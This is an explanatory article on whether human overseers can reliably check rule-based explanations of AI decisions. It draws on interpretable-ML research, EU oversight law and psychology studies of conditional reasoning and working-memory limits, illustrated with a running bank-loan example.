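# Can Human Overseers Check Logical Explanations of AI Decisions?

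## What does it mean to check a logical explanation?

A logical explanation of an AI decision expresses it as if-then rules, a decision tree or a formula made of "and", "or" and "not". Programmers wrote such rules by hand for the expert systems of the 1970s, and algorithms can now learn them from data. Machine learning models help to decide who gets credit or parole, and many of them are black boxes, meaning that outsiders cannot follow the computation because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A loan officer or a judge can at least read a set of rules and object to it.

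An overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's decision or rule. Overseeing a system by reading its rules works only if people read the rules correctly. Experiments can test whether they do. What the experiments measure depends on the form of the rules, the kind of check and how the researchers score performance.

### One set of rules in several forms

Take a bank whose system knows four yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether income is high, whether there is a recent default on a debt, whether there is a guarantor, and whether employment is long. It works like this:

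- If income is high and there is no recent default, approve.
- If there is a guarantor and employment is long, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

This is a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules that a reader can consider one at a time. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines each rule as some conditions joined by "and", paired with a label. An applicant who meets the conditions of exactly one rule gets its label. The designer must also choose a fallback for people who match no rule (here, refusal) and a tie-break for people who match several. The bank needs no tie-break because both of its rules lead to approval. These provisions are easy to overlook, but one or the other decided between 14% and 22% of cases in the paper's experiments.

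An ordered rule list joins its rules with "else". The bank could write: if there is a guarantor and employment is long, approve; else if there is a recent default, refuse; else if income is high, approve; else refuse. Every applicant gets the same answer as before. The third rule mentions only high income, but it covers only high-income applicants who have no recent default and do not have both a guarantor and long employment. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore include the conditions of all the rules above a rule when they measure it in an ordered list.

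A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each path from the root to a leaf amounts to a rule. With "recent default?" at the root, the bank's tree has seven leaves, because the questions about guarantor and employment turn up on both sides. In return, the paths of a tree normally exclude one another, as Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, so there are no ties to break. The same decisions also fit into a single formula, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

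approve = (high income ∧ ¬recent default) ∨ (guarantor ∧ long employment)

All of these forms cover every possible applicant, whereas a minimal sufficient reason covers only one decision. It is a set of facts that guarantees the outcome whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed. Suppose the system refuses a loan to an applicant with high income, a recent default, a guarantor and short employment. The minimal sufficient reason is "recent default and short employment", because the default prevents approval under the income rule and the short employment prevents approval under the guarantor rule. This reason is brief, but the overseer learns very little from it about who gets a loan.

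### Are the rules the model?

A decision set can be the machine learning model itself or an approximation of a more complex model, such as a neural network (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*). The two look identical on the page. If the bank's computer decides by following the three lines above, those lines are the model. If a neural network makes the decisions and an analyst afterwards fits three lines to its answers, the lines are an approximation, and the overseer needs to know their fidelity, which is how closely they match what the model does. A simple measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for building such approximations. It searches for a small number of compact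 decision sets, optimising fidelity and interpretability together.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to the whole approach. She argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself, so a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. Even if the rules match the network for 90% of 1,000 loan applicants, the two give different answers for the other 100, and nothing in the rules shows which 100.

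An explanation can also agree closely with a model's outputs while giving a false account of how the model reached them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a rule that predicts arrest from race could reproduce many of the model's outputs. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own race-based model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. What an overseer learns from reading the rules therefore applies to the model only to the extent that the rules are faithful to it.

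European law gives these checks some weight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Credit assessment is among the high-risk uses, as the National Law Review notes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract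 because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The customer may ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted by the data protection site datenschutz-notizen. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). "Actually applied" seems to require fidelity, so a loose approximation might well be insufficient. Neither Article 14 nor the quoted passage requires the explanation to take the form of rules.

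### Four things an overseer might do

Lage and colleagues gave people three tasks, each of which can be applied to the refused applicant above (high income, recent default, guarantor, short employment).

**Simulation** means using the rules and an input to work out what the system will output. The overseer tries the income rule, which fails on the default, then the guarantor rule, which fails on employment, and concludes that the output will be "refuse".

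**Verification** starts from an output and asks whether it follows. Shown this applicant together with the answer "approve", the overseer should reject the answer.

**A counterfactual question** asks whether the answer would change if one input were different. The applicant would get the loan under the guarantor rule with long employment, or under the income rule without the default. Removing the guarantor would not change the answer.

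People can do all of these tasks using only the rules and the case. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, call such tasks intrinsic, and call tasks that also require facts about the world extrinsic. Spotting that a system is about to make a mistake is an extrinsic task, and they concede that researchers ultimately care about tasks of this kind. Extrinsic tasks are harder to study because participants bring different knowledge to them.

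**Validation** means judging whether a rule has the wanted result in every case it allows, not just for a single applicant. Suppose the bank has a policy of never approving anybody with a recent default. An overseer who reads the rules will be reassured to find "no recent default" in the first line, but the guarantor rule has no condition on default. An applicant with a recent default, a guarantor and long employment therefore gets the loan, in violation of the policy.

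Four yes-or-no facts make 16 kinds of applicant. Eight of them have a recent default, and the system approves two of those eight. Checking 16 cases is tedious but possible, but 20 such facts would make more than a million. A sensible overseer therefore checks whether each rule that ends in approval excludes applicants with a recent default, which means noticing when a condition is missing. The tree makes this fault easier to see, because one of the three leaves on the "recent default" branch is an approval. A different policy, such as one about guarantors, would be easier to check with a different tree. Experiments are needed to show how often people find such gaps in practice. Someone who correctly works out the system's decision for every kind of applicant could still miss this one.

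### Keeping score

The obvious score for an overseer, accuracy (the share of correct answers), can be badly misleading. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 rule sets, 50 of which break the bank's policy. Rejecting one of those 50 is a hit, and rejecting any of the others is a false alarm.

| | Bad rule sets rejected (hits) | Good rule sets rejected (false alarms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting overseer | 26 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 74% |
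| Wary overseer | 37 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 74% |

The two overseers are equally accurate, but the trusting one lets 24 faulty rule sets through and the wary one 13. Psychologists would suspect the trusting overseer of affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a rule valid whether or not it is. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If only 5 rule sets in 100 were faulty, an overseer who approved everything unread would be 95% accurate and catch no faults. Where missing a fault does more harm than needlessly rechecking a sound rule set, the hit rate is the first figure to ask for, along with the false alarm rate, because an overseer who rejected everything would also have a perfect hit rate.

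Any score also needs to be compared with chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. If the bank sorted applicants into four interest-rate bands, chance level would be 25% for simulation but still 50% for verification ("is band B right?"). An accuracy of 60% would then be respectable for simulation but only slightly better than guessing for verification.

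### How large is a rule set?

There are several ways to measure the size of an explanation, and they do not always move together.

| Measure | Definition | The loan rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | If-then lines in the set | 3, or 2 without the final refusal |
| Terms per rule | Conditions in the "if" part | 2 |
| Symbol count | Inputs and connectives in the formula, without brackets | 8 |
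| Nesting depth | Layers of "and", "or", "not" or "if" inside one another | 3 ("not" inside "and" inside "or") |
| Cognitive chunks | Intermediate concepts that the rules reuse | 0 |

Lage and colleagues use "cognitive chunk" to mean a combination of inputs that may recur in the rules, whether or not it has a name. The bank might define "backed" as "has a guarantor and long employment" and shorten its rule to "if backed, approve". The reader then has one more definition to remember, and has to go back to it to discover that it leaves out defaults.

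Some of these numbers depend on wording as much as on content. To repair the loan rules, the bank can add "no recent default" to the guarantor rule, which takes the formula from 8 symbols to 11. Or it can write

approve = ¬recent default ∧ (high income ∨ (guarantor ∧ long employment))

which gives exactly the same decisions in 8 symbols, with the policy in plain view at the front.

The size that matters also varies with the task. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish local complexity, the number of conditions in the rule or tree path behind one decision, from global complexity, which includes the number of rules and the depth and number of leaves of a whole tree. An overseer can confirm an approval in a decision set by finding one matching rule, but has to rule out every other rule to confirm a refusal by the fallback. Validation nearly always involves global size, so a system can give short,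 clear reasons for each decision and still be very hard to validate.

### Why expect people to manage rules at all?

Rudin's case for rules begins with accuracy. For structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Her main example is a rule list for predicting rearrest within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. Its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having more factors also creates more chances for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain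 an error.

CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Rudin complains that older methods, which add conditions one at a time, may use 200 conditions where 5 would do.

Lakkaraju and colleagues add that rules refer directly to the inputs, so a doctor or teacher can criticise them from experience, and that no rule in a decision set depends on the ones above it. In their study, 47 students answered questions more accurately using a decision set than using an ordered list. Guidotti and colleagues are less confident than Rudin about the accuracy of interpretable models. They expect these models to lose some accuracy where relationships are highly nonlinear, and rule-based models to become unwieldy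 as rules and branches multiply.

Zachary Lipton raises a deeper doubt, about readability itself, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He proposes a strict test called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Rules have no special standing under this test, so a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The test is still in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

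Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their titles suggest, because Rudin defends short models and Lipton's doubts are about long ones. The Broward County list would pass Lipton's test with almost any reader, but a tree with 200 conditions probably would not. The cutoff between them is harder to place. Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective and suggests that the limits of human cognition narrow the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, which still leaves designers a lot of room.

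## Which inferences do people get wrong even when the rule is short?

People can draw wrong inferences from even a one-line rule. Psychologists have tested people on single if-then sentences since the 1960s, and participants keep making the same few mistakes. Software engineers with training in logic make some of them too.

### Four conclusions from one rule

Under the guarantor rule, if an applicant is "backed" (has a guarantor and long employment), the bank approves the loan. A reader who learns one more fact about an applicant might draw one of four conclusions.

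| Inference | What the reader learns | What the reader concludes | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The applicant is backed | The bank approves | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The bank refuses | The applicant is not backed | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The bank approves | The applicant is backed | No |
| Denying the antecedent | The applicant is not backed | The bank refuses | No |

The last two are fallacies because there may be another way to get a loan. At this bank, applicants with high income and no recent default also get approval.

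Almost everybody draws modus ponens. Modus tollens is the next most common inference, followed by the two fallacies, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, at about the same rate as each other, according to *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025). *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) pooled 39 experiments with 2,378 participants and excluded the few who did not draw modus ponens. Of the rest, 42% drew all four inferences, which was the most common combination, and only 18% drew the two valid inferences and neither fallacy. Adding up the combinations shows that at least 67% drew modus tollens and at least 56% affirmed the consequent.

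Drawing all four inferences is reasonable if "if" means "if and only if", as it often does in conversation. A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can go out" usually also means that you can't go out if you don't tidy it. *If and only if people were logical!* (Blochowiak, Castelain and colleagues) traces the fallacies to this habit of adding to what the words strictly mean. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who work with software requirements and found that they disagreed over whether the "if" part was merely enough for the "then" part or also necessary for it.

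The correct reading of the bank's rules depends on how many of them the overseer sees. The full set ends with "otherwise, refuse", so applicants get a loan if and only if they meet one of the two approval rules. A single approval rule shows only that applicants who meet it get a loan, not that everyone else is refused. The advertised advantage of a decision set is that people can read each rule on its own, but "if and only if" is the wrong reading when they do. An overseer who sees only the guarantor rule and concludes that the bank refuses everyone without a guarantor will be wrong about every such applicant who qualifies on income.

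### Looking for the case that breaks the rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of whether people look for counterexamples. The participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, some other letter, a 3 and a 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant has to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

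The cards to turn over are the D, which might have a wrong number on its back, and the 7, which might have a D. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter with a 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and compared the four standard selections for three kinds of rule.

| Cards chosen | Abstract rule | Everyday rule | Rule about what people may do |
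|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

The everyday and permission rules were about different things, but the cards played the same roles. These percentages are inflated because they leave out everyone who made some other selection. In one experiment, 20 of 351 participants (6%) chose correctly.

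Many participants simply pick the cards named in the rule, a tendency known as matching bias, which can produce right answers by accident. If the rule were "if there is a D, there is not a 3", someone who matched would again choose the D and the 3, and would be correct, because only a D paired with a 3 can break that rule. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the person understood the rule.

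People do much better at catching rule-breakers. In one experiment, participants had to decide which people might be breaking the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most participants in studies of this kind see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the underage person's drink.

Overseers face both versions of the problem. Auditing the policy "if there is a recent default, refuse" resembles the beer problem, and the auditor should open the files of applicants with a default and of applicants who got a loan. Checking fidelity is more like the card problem. If an analyst has fitted the rule "if backed, approve" to a neural network, the overseer should test it by looking at backed applicants and at refusals. Someone who picks the cases named in the rule will look at backed applicants and approvals instead, but no approval can be a counterexample.

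### Negations, illusions and beliefs

Negating "and" and "or" causes trouble of its own. The income rule requires high income and no recent default. If the rule does not cover an applicant, then the applicant has a low income or a recent default, or both, but a hasty reader may conclude that both are true. In symbols:

¬(A ∧ B) = ¬A ∨ ¬B

¬(A ∨ B) = ¬A ∧ ¬B

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird holds that people reason with mental models, which are pictures of the possibilities in which a statement is true. "Not both" leaves three possibilities to picture (A alone, B alone, neither) and "neither" leaves one, so his theory predicts that the first line is harder than the second. He and his colleagues found this difference in experiments.

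The theory explains the difficulty of modus tollens in much the same way, as Ragni and colleagues describe in their analysis of the four inferences. On hearing "if A then B", people picture A together with B, and keep a vague mental note that there are other possibilities. Modus ponens follows from that picture at once. Modus tollens requires them to fill in the rest:

- A and B
- not A and not B
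- not A and B

Until then, they cannot see that A is false in every case where B is false. "If and only if" allows only the first two possibilities, so the theory predicts that modus tollens will be easier with it. A rival explanation, which Oaksford and Chater (2003) summarise, is that the mind has a built-in rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens. On that account, people must suppose A, derive B, notice the contradiction and give up A.

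Mental models also leave out what is false, and this led Johnson-Laird to predict illusory inferences: problems to which nearly everybody gives the same wrong answer with confidence. In one of them, exactly one of these statements is true of a hand of cards:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

The hand cannot contain an ace, because an ace would make both the king statement and the queen statement true, and only one statement is true. Nearly all participants say an ace is possible because they picture the king statement as true, see that an ace would fit, and stop. They don't picture the queen statement as false, which would rule out the ace.

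Readers may make a similar mistake with decision sets. If they stop at the first matching rule, they will miss any second rule that the same facts trigger, and so will not apply the tie-break.

Then there is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Compare two arguments about a credit system:

- If an applicant has a recent default, the system refuses. This applicant has no default. So the system approves.
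- If an applicant has savings, the system refuses. This applicant has savings. So the system refuses.

The argument about defaults sounds sensible but is a fallacy, while the one about savings is valid despite its absurd conclusion. Experienced loan officers have the strongest beliefs about credit and may be the most tempted to confuse what the rules imply with what they should imply. The absurd conclusion doesn't matter for verification, but in validation it is a sign that the savings rule needs fixing.

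### Are these really errors?

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater dispute the standard by which all these answers count as wrong. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it must be true whenever the premises are. But premises are rarely certain in ordinary life, and Oaksford and Chater think people sensibly judge how probable the conclusion is. The book *Human Reasoning* describes a "new paradigm" in the field, in which Bayesian probability replaces classical logic as the measure of good reasoning.

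On this account, "if backed, approve" means that approval is very likely given backing, and people accept each of the four inferences to the extent that its conclusion is probable. Suppose the neural network treats 1,000 applicants as follows:

| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Backed | 450 | 50 |
| Not backed | 150 | 350 |

Modus ponens is then right for 450 of the 500 backed applicants (90%). Modus tollens is right for 350 of the 400 refusals (87.5%), affirming the consequent for 450 of the 600 approvals (75%), and denying the antecedent for 350 of the 500 applicants without backing (70%). People accept the inferences in much the same order.

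*Optimal data selection* applies similar reasoning to Wason's cards and concludes that people's most frequent choices are rational. The argument depends on both things mentioned in the rule being rare. Suppose a bank suspects that forged payslips set off its fraud alarm, and that both forgeries and alarms are rare. Staff will learn more from opening a few files that set off the alarm than from opening a few of the thousands that did not, since nearly all of those contain genuine payslips. Choosing the 3 in Wason's task is like opening the files that set off the alarm.

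Ragni and colleagues found evidence against the probabilistic theory as a description of how people think. They compared each experiment on the four inferences with 10,000 simulations in which people drew each inference independently of the others. Real participants' answers were more regular than the simulated ones. The researchers took this to rule out the probabilistic theory, which they read as treating the inferences as independent. Among the remaining theories, mental models fitted best when participants produced their own conclusions. A variant in which reasoning from "if" to "then" is easier than the reverse fitted best when they judged a given conclusion, as in verification. When they chose from a list, the best fit was a theory in which people judge a conditional by supposing that its "if" part is true. Johnson-Laird was one of the researchers, yet his original theory fitted best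 in only one of the three tasks. These results don't settle whether the answers are mistakes.

However, the dispute makes little difference to somebody who must apply a rule exactly. The bank has defined what its rules mean, and its computer follows them exactly. An overseer who denies the antecedent in the example above will be right 70% of the time, which may be good enough for guessing about strangers, but will be wrong about 150 people. The probabilistic view is more useful for explaining why such errors persist. If people are using habits that work well elsewhere, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

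### Do trained people make the same mistakes?

Most of the participants in these experiments had no reason to know any logic, but Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998), in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew Z, a mathematical notation that software engineers use to state precisely what a program must do. Of these, 72 were staff and 26 were students at academic institutions, and 22 were professionals from industry. On average they had used Z for 4.6 years, and 110 had studied formal logic. Thirty-one rated themselves as novices, 54 as proficient and 35 as expert.

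The researchers ran separate studies of "if", "and", "or", and the quantifiers "some" and "all". In the study of "if", 20 people worked with abstract rules about colours and shapes, and another 20 worked with realistic rules about topics such as library databases and missile guidance. Each person answered 16 questions, which covered the four inferences with and without negations in each half of the rule. Every question had four possible answers, one of them "nothing follows", so guessing would score 25% on average. Nobody was supervised or under time pressure.

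One question used the rule that if a nuclear reactor's cooler temperature exceeds the maximum, the status report will not be "Ok". When the report is not "Ok", the correct answer is that you can't conclude anything about the temperature, because something else might be wrong with the reactor. Concluding that the cooler is too hot is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Accuracy was 79% with abstract rules and 90% with realistic ones. It was 98% for modus ponens and 83% for modus tollens. The paper is inconsistent about the two fallacies. It reports 73% correct for denying the antecedent and 85% for affirming the consequent, but its commentary describes affirming the consequent as the hardest of the four inferences, with up to 45% of participants committing that fallacy, compared with up to 30% for denying the antecedent. Affirming the consequent is also the hardest in the paper's statistical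 model. Swapping the two printed labels would resolve the inconsistency, so a misprint seems likely, though this is only an inference. Either way, a sizeable minority of trained participants reasoned fallaciously from a one-line rule.

The participants' errors followed patterns also seen in reasoning with everyday language. With abstract rules, they showed signs of matching bias and of a preference for conclusions that contain a "not". Oaksford, Chater and Larkin attribute that preference to probability. Far more things are not blue than are blue, so a negative conclusion is usually more likely to be true. Participants also showed signs of belief bias with realistic rules, even though realism helped overall.

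Formal notation sometimes helped people to reason. *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* reports this for its experiments on "and" and "or", where few everyday errors carried over into the notation. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) reports that many errors did carry over with "some" and "all". On many tasks outside the study of "if", people given abstract material did better than those given realistic material.

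Vinter and colleagues were especially interested in errors that several people shared. In their pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. The researchers point out that a team may overlook such errors in a walk-through or peer review. A bank would have the same problem if it asked a second overseer to confirm the first one's reading of a rule, because both might misread it the same way.

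### Predicting who will get it wrong

Vinter and colleagues turned the results for "if" into a formula for the probability of a correct answer. It starts from a score, z, which is the sum of these numbers:

| Component | Contribution to z |
|---|---|
| Starting value, after the model's averaging correction | 2.378 |
| Abstract content | −0.879 |
| Modus ponens | +2.917 |
| Modus tollens | +0.701 |
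| Denying the antecedent | +0.861 |
| Novice | −1.777 |
| Proficient user | −0.021 |

Realistic content, affirming the consequent and expert status add nothing, because they are the baseline. The probability of answering correctly is then

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

The paper gives the example of a missile system with the rule "if the current position differs from the target, report a miss". When the system reports a hit, the reader needs modus tollens to conclude that the missile is at the target. For an expert with realistic content, z = 2.378 + 0.701 = 3.079, so the probability of a correct inference is 0.956. For a novice who sees the same rule with single letters in place of meaningful names, z = 3.079 − 0.879 − 1.777 = 0.423, and the probability drops to 0.60.

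Now rewrite the rule as "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target". The meaning is the same, but modus ponens is now enough. The expert's risk of error falls from 4.4% to 0.5%. The novice's falls from about 40% to 6.7% with single letters, and to 2.9% if the rule also uses realistic names. Working through the formula for every inference gives these probabilities of a correct answer:

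| Inference | Expert, realistic | Expert, abstract | Novice, realistic | Novice, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| Rejecting denial of the antecedent | 96.2% | 91.4% | 81.2% | 64.2% |
| Modus tollens | 95.6% | 90.0% | 78.6% | 60.4% |
| Rejecting affirmation of the consequent | 91.5% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 43.1% |

Loomes and Vinter (1996) had already suggested, in *Formal methods*, that choosing an equivalent form of a rule can reduce error. This seems easy to do, but it helps only with the question the writer had in mind. Someone who knows the missile is off target and wants to know what the system will report could use modus ponens with the original rule but needs modus tollens with the rewritten one. A bank would therefore have to decide whether its overseers will mostly reason from applicants' facts to decisions or from decisions back to facts.

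The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model classified 87.8% of the answers correctly, but about 85% of all answers were right, so predicting "correct" every time would have done almost as well. The model accounts for 18% of the variation in the data, and the researchers call it tentative. It is also based on 40 people, who rated their own expertise. The large advantage of modus ponens, which agrees with the other experiments, seems solid, as does the poor performance of novices.

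Selecting more intelligent people might not solve all of novices' difficulties. Attridge and Inglis combined data from several earlier studies and found that more intelligent participants were better at rejecting the two fallacies but no more likely to draw modus tollens.

### A more favourable result

Sixteen years later, *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 computing students in Klagenfurt on Z specifications, after they had been learning the notation for about two months. The students answered 83% of questions about a single implication correctly, and did just as well (82.5%) when "if A then B" was rewritten as the logically equivalent "not A, or B". The paper concludes that implications are widely understood and that specification writers need not avoid them.

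They present this as a challenge to Vinter and colleagues, but the earlier participants scored similarly, averaging about 85% on conditionals. The real difference may be in the tasks. The students received a small specification with input data and picked out the possible results, which is close to simulation and relies heavily on modus ponens. Vinter's participants also had to reason backwards and recognise when nothing followed.

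The students also preferred forward reasoning. Most favored "if i is less than j, then s(i) is less than s(j)" over the equivalent rule that starts from s(i) and s(j) and works back. Accuracy fell to 66% when one implication was nested inside another.

The students' lowest score, 63%, was on operations that the specification only partly described. In Z, a variable that an operation does not mention can end up with any value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that the students read the specifications like programs, in which a variable keeps its value until some line changes it. Overseers face a similar gap in the bank's guarantor rule, which does not mention defaults.

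## How many conditions can a person combine at once?

Someone applying the bank's rules has to keep several facts about the applicant in mind while working out what follows from them. To judge how many conditions are too many, machine learning researchers often cite a well-known number from psychology, seven. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), for example, recommends short logical models partly because people can handle only 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. Later research points to a smaller number and suggests that researchers should count something other than the conditions on the page.

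### Seven items or four?

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956), which compared three kinds of experiment. People could reliably sort tones by pitch into about seven categories. They could repeat back a list of about seven digits or words. When dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, they could say how many there were without error up to five or six.

Miller warned against treating these results as a single limit and suspected that their similarity was a coincidence. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) reports that Miller wrote the article for a lecture, which he agreed to give only when he saw that the number could connect his separate lines of research. Miller told Cowan in 2000 that he had known all along of a memory task in which people managed only about four items, but was "stuck with 7" because of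 the sorting results.

None of these tasks is much like checking a rule. A memory test measures what people can repeat after the list is gone, whereas an overseer can reread the rules at any time. The seven items are also chunks, which are familiar units of any size. The string FBICIAUSA is nine letters, but three chunks to anyone who knows the abbreviations. Miller describes how a researcher, Sidney Smith, trained himself to translate groups of ones and zeros into single digits. Smith could then repeat back about 40 ones and zeros, compared with nine for people without the training. A designer therefore can't convert a limit of seven chunks into a fixed number of conditions.

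*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and put the limit at three to five chunks. Estimates like this come from tasks that stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items.

Some psychologists still defend a number closer to seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared tasks that the two camps use. In one, people saw an array of coloured squares and had to notice whether one later changed colour. Their estimated capacity was higher when they saw the squares for five seconds than for about an eighth of a second, probably because they had time to group them. In the other task, people had to press a different key for each feature of a shape, which gave an estimate about one unit higher than the brief version of the squares task. The researchers attribute this difference to the mental procedure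 for doing the squares task, which they think takes up one unit. If so, an overseer also needs some capacity to remember what they are looking for.

When memory is overloaded, people often remember the items but lose track of which goes where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists and found more errors with longer lists. In most errors, people gave another word from the same list, and they very rarely gave a word that was not on it. An overseer checking the bank's rules could similarly remember that "no recent default" is a condition but attach it to the guarantor rule. They can correct this by looking again, but only if they suspect a mistake.

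### Conditions that interact

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that psychologists should measure reasoning capacity by relational complexity rather than by number of items. Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must consider together because they interact. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, there are two variables, money and restaurant. If people also spend more on important occasions, but mostly when they have plenty of money, the importance of the occasion is a third variable. If hunger also makes them extravagant, except when they are really poor, hunger is a fourth. They suggest that people can process roughly one four-variable relation at a time.

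In this theory, a task is as complex as its hardest step when done by the least demanding method available. Counting peas in a box takes many steps, but each one takes little mental effort.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested the limit on 30 academics who were used to interpreting this type of data. Each problem consisted of a set of bar graphs and an incomplete description, which participants had to complete so that it matched the graphs. The variables were fictitious, to make it harder to fall back on familiar groupings. A description of this kind about a bank might run as follows, with each line adding one more factor:

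- Long employment raises the approval rate more for applicants with a guarantor than for those without one (two factors, 4 bars).
- That difference is larger for applicants with high income than for those with low income (three factors, 8 bars).
- The gap between the income groups is itself larger for applicants without a recent default (four factors, 16 bars).

In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three factors and four. With five factors, participants did no better than chance. They also became less confident as the problems got harder. A typical comment on the four-factor problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

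This experiment is a better guide for overseers than Miller's seven, because the graphs accompanied the descriptions and nobody had to memorise them. The limit evidently remains even when people have the material in view. But this was one experiment with 30 people, who were probably better at such problems than most overseers would be. The researchers also chose problems that are hard to break into parts, and most written rules are easier to break up.

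According to the university's account, Halford worries that overloaded workers may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision. The experiment did not test this. Such a failure would be dangerous in an overseer because a simplified check still produces an answer.

### Breaking a rule into steps

Segmentation means dividing a problem into parts that a person can deal with one after another. Rules made of "and" and "or" are easy to segment. An overseer applying a rule with ten conditions can check them one at a time, stopping at the first that fails if they are joined by "and", or at the first that holds if they are joined by "or". The overseer has to keep only one result in mind, so the rule is tedious to apply but has low relational complexity.

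A cap on the number of conditions is therefore a crude safeguard. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite a limit of four or five interacting variables as a reason to keep explanations small. Their method looks for the few inputs that best predict a model's decisions, up to a maximum that the user sets. They add that every extra input multiplies the number of combinations. This matters to a reader who must consider all the combinations together, but not to one who can take the conditions one at a time.

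Some problems are hard to divide into parts. Halford, Wilson and Phillips give the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", which readers have to consider as a whole before they can tell who did what. The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. They also discuss a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The day before yesterday was Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the steps are.

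Overseers face the same difficulty when they ask a question about the rules in general. Does it help to have a guarantor? At the bank, that depends on the other three facts. A guarantor makes a difference only if employment is long and the applicant also has a low income or a recent default, which covers three of the eight combinations of those facts. It is possible to get there in steps:

1. If employment is short, a guarantor makes no difference.
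2. If employment is long, check whether the income rule already approves the applicant. If it does, a guarantor again makes no difference.
3. In all remaining cases, a guarantor turns a refusal into an approval.

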